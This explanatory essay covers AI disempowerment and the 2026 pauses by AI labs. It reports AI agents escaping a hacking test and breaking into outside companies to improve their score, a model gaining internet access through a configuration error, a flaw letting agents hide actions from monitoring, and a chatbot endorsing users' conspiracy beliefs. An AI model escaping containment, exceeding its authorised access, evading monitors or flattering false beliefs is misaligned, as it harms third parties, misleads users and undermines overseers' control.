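In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a program called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the program, so an elected politician could still overrule it.

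The legal power to overrule software has little effect if people don't have time to use it. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a bombing target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

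These cases are spread over many countries and years, so they do not show how common such decisions have become. The rate at which officials reject the software's recommendations would be a better measure, but governments rarely publish it. Even then, a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that officials have stopped checking.

### Losing control one conversation at a time

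People can also hand decisions to AI in private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could have these effects. They used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe, and failing to correct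 a wrong statistic as mild.

| What the conversation contained | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

In the second group, for example, some users acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. In the third, some sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it because the messages did not sound like them. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The danger is concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three effects, compared with less than 1% in software development.

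The true rates could be higher or lower. Many people who regret following advice never go back and tell the chatbot, which would make the figures too low. The ratings are also less precise than they look. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and that range would include a model rating a moderate case as severe.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The higher ratings also weaken Jedlička's hope that people will resist when they feel they are losing a freedom, since these users seem to have liked what was happening. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

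The study concerns a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone who lets Claude write every message to a boyfriend may still have a job, savings and a vote. But Sharma and colleagues suggest the two kinds could be connected through work. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans still appear to be doing it. The study's data come from consumer conversations and cannot show whether this is happening in firms.

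### Which signs of decoupling had appeared

Some American figures for 2026 are consistent with the start of decoupling. The labour share was at a record low, investment in computing was growing far faster than the economy, and young people were finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. Each also has an ordinary explanation, such as inflation, an investment boom or a slow market for new hires.

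The more distinctive signs of replacement were absent. Employment had not collapsed while output rose, and total hours worked had risen slightly over the year. Households were still the main buyers, and wages still supplied much of the government's revenue. Every business in the trials relied on human money, customers and physical labour.

This is good evidence that decoupling had not gone far, but it is of little help in predicting how the process would end. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do most tasks and then fall quickly, so an economy could look healthy ten years before a collapse.

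Some of the predicted changes could not be measured well in 2026. Employment statistics count managers as fully employed even if they approve every AI recommendation without reading it, and a firm's accounts do not show whether people or AI made its decisions. Statistics on health and lifespan take time to appear, so welfare could start falling before anyone could confirm it. AI companies may be the best place to look for early signs, since AI has taken over more of the work there, but they have commercial reasons to keep the evidence secret.

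## What the 2026 attempts to slow AI development show

In 2026 the companies building the most capable AI said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast, and two of them paused parts of their own work for days or weeks. These events give better evidence than any earlier year about whether competitors who see a danger can slow down, but the evidence is limited to two main companies and a handful of pauses.

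### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company should have before it builds more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in the race model takes only as much care as its lead allows.

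By July many of the industry's own employees were describing this pressure. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" launched with signatures from 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI progress but does not ask anyone to pause.

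The letter shows that people in the AI race would welcome a joint limit, as firms in the layoff trap would. A company slowing down while its rivals kept going would be better evidence against the trap.

### What set off each pause

Five acts of restraint come closest to that:

| When | Company | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents attacked other companies |
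| August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No incident |

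In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's first pause followed in August, when it stopped some of its training and put more resources into safety, according to Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

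In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, OpenAI closed them, and training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

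OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had dropped plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

In all four cases, a company held back after its own models had misbehaved. A developer whose software breaks into a stranger's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has a selfish reason to stop and fix the software whatever its rivals do. In the layoff trap, most of the harm falls on others. The pauses therefore show that competition does not stop developers from fixing faults that could seriously harm their own business, but they are weaker evidence that developers would hold back to spare other people a loss.

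Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain that way, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

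The six-week pause was a real sacrifice. If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, a rival that kept working would lengthen its models' horizon by about 25% in that time. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which would recover some of the lost time, and better security for its weights also protects its own property. The delay was also short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls it "very substantial", but he also says there that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could wait six weeks and still be ahead.

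### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Anthropic also announced that, on a trial basis, it will wait 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring a longer wait, which Mynavi News gives as about 60 to 90 days. He also proposes compulsory risk assessments and audits, and a public authority that could block training or release.

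Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days. A 14-day wait would add at most 12% to each generation, and less if the previous model could do much of the same research. If AI shortened a generation to 30 days, the same wait could add 47%, and a 90-day wait could make each generation take four times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows progress proportionally more if AI greatly accelerates its own development, which is the situation Amodei fears.

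OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal a few hours later. They want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring this with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare because laboratories calculate them differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The proposal does not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

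### Asking for a slower pace while building

Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

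Both leading companies continued to release models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market that month, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company caught in a trap would behave this way, but so would one that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much.

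Amodei's reasons for not stopping go beyond competition. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival, so he might oppose a full stop even if every other developer agreed to one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say directly whether he would oppose a full stop in that case, because the answer would show how much of Anthropic's behaviour is due to the race.

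Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in it. Consistent with this, when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, OpenAI promptly made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says that neither company has fully kept it, partly because full access would expose trade secrets. Rivals may be more willing to copy a precaution that takes little effort than one that slows them down.

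Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, by 5% in one report and 16% in another, so investors did not obviously punish restraint, though a broker also recommended the shares that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace would suit AI companies because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, a joint slowdown could raise profits, and a court might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A limit set by law would avoid that problem, so the companies' restraint depends partly on the government.

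### What governments did

The US government had already shown that it could stop a company's release without waiting for its rivals to agree. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

President Trump refused to go further, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He may have had economic reasons as well as concerns about rivalry with China, since Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reviews the results. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*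 explains that the agreement carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

In December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and said they would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

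State laws are binding but require less than Amodei proposes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not let officials stop a training run. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy this law and kept another for its own decisions, which suggests that a company can comply without changing what it does. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

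Congress might do more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto such a bill.

The United States and China began talks on AI, but the talks did not produce limits. In September both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.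 In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A channel for discussing incidents could still prevent a war that neither side wants. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, American officials could call and explain. Both governments would gain from that call, so an agreement to keep the channel open is much easier to uphold than one that requires each side to give up an advantage.

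### What pace the public wants

Surveys suggest most Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

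The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults later that year. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI more capable than people should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. More than 50,000 people have also signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but people who sign petitions are not a representative sample of the public.

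Gallup's figure is the more reliable of the two because Gallup was not campaigning for an answer. But Gallup asked about keeping safety rules, which people can want without wanting a pause. Most of its respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so some of the 80% might change their minds if slowing down meant falling behind China. Neither survey measured how much income people would give up, and both came before the incidents of 2026.

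Voters may still have influence over AI even though federal policy does not match what these majorities want. Elections cover many issues, and a voter who wants slower AI may care more about prices or health care. A government that still refused to act after AI had become the main issue in an election would be stronger evidence that voters had lost influence.

### Why a slow decline might not prompt a pause

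None of the five pauses was a response to lost jobs, lower consumption or poorer health. Amodei mentions economic disruption among AI's risks, but neither of his two reasons for slowing down in September concerned it. A break-in has a date, a victim and a program that somebody can switch off. But if thousands of firms each automated a little more over ten years and people lost influence as a result, there would be no obvious day to pause and no single company clearly at fault.

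The controls in the White House accord could also miss such a decline. Auditors will check whether models do what their developers intend. But a company could pass those audits while its customers used its models to replace their staff.

Those customers matter as much as the developers. In 2026, only companies that build AI showed restraint, whereas the layoff trap concerns companies that use it. Delaying the training of the next model does not stop a bank from automating its back office with a model already on sale. Two or three leading developers can also watch one another and agree on rules much more easily than thousands of employers can.

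Events in 2026 give some support to Jedlička's idea that people might act on a prediction before it comes true. Employees signed the letter, and Anthropic delayed its model, partly because they feared AI that improves itself without human help, which did not yet exist. By November some of the language had moved closer to the worry about disempowerment. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. But he was describing what superintelligence might do, and recent break-ins had made the fears that led to action vivid.

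The race model predicts short pauses that fit inside a company's lead, and the record so far fits this prediction. But a company that sincerely wanted to be careful might also begin with short pauses, so the five cases don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's decision in January could help. If Anthropic decided that its safeguards were still inadequate and kept waiting while a rival overtook it, that would be hard to explain with the race model. If it started on time, that would be weak evidence for either explanation, because the safeguards might really be ready.
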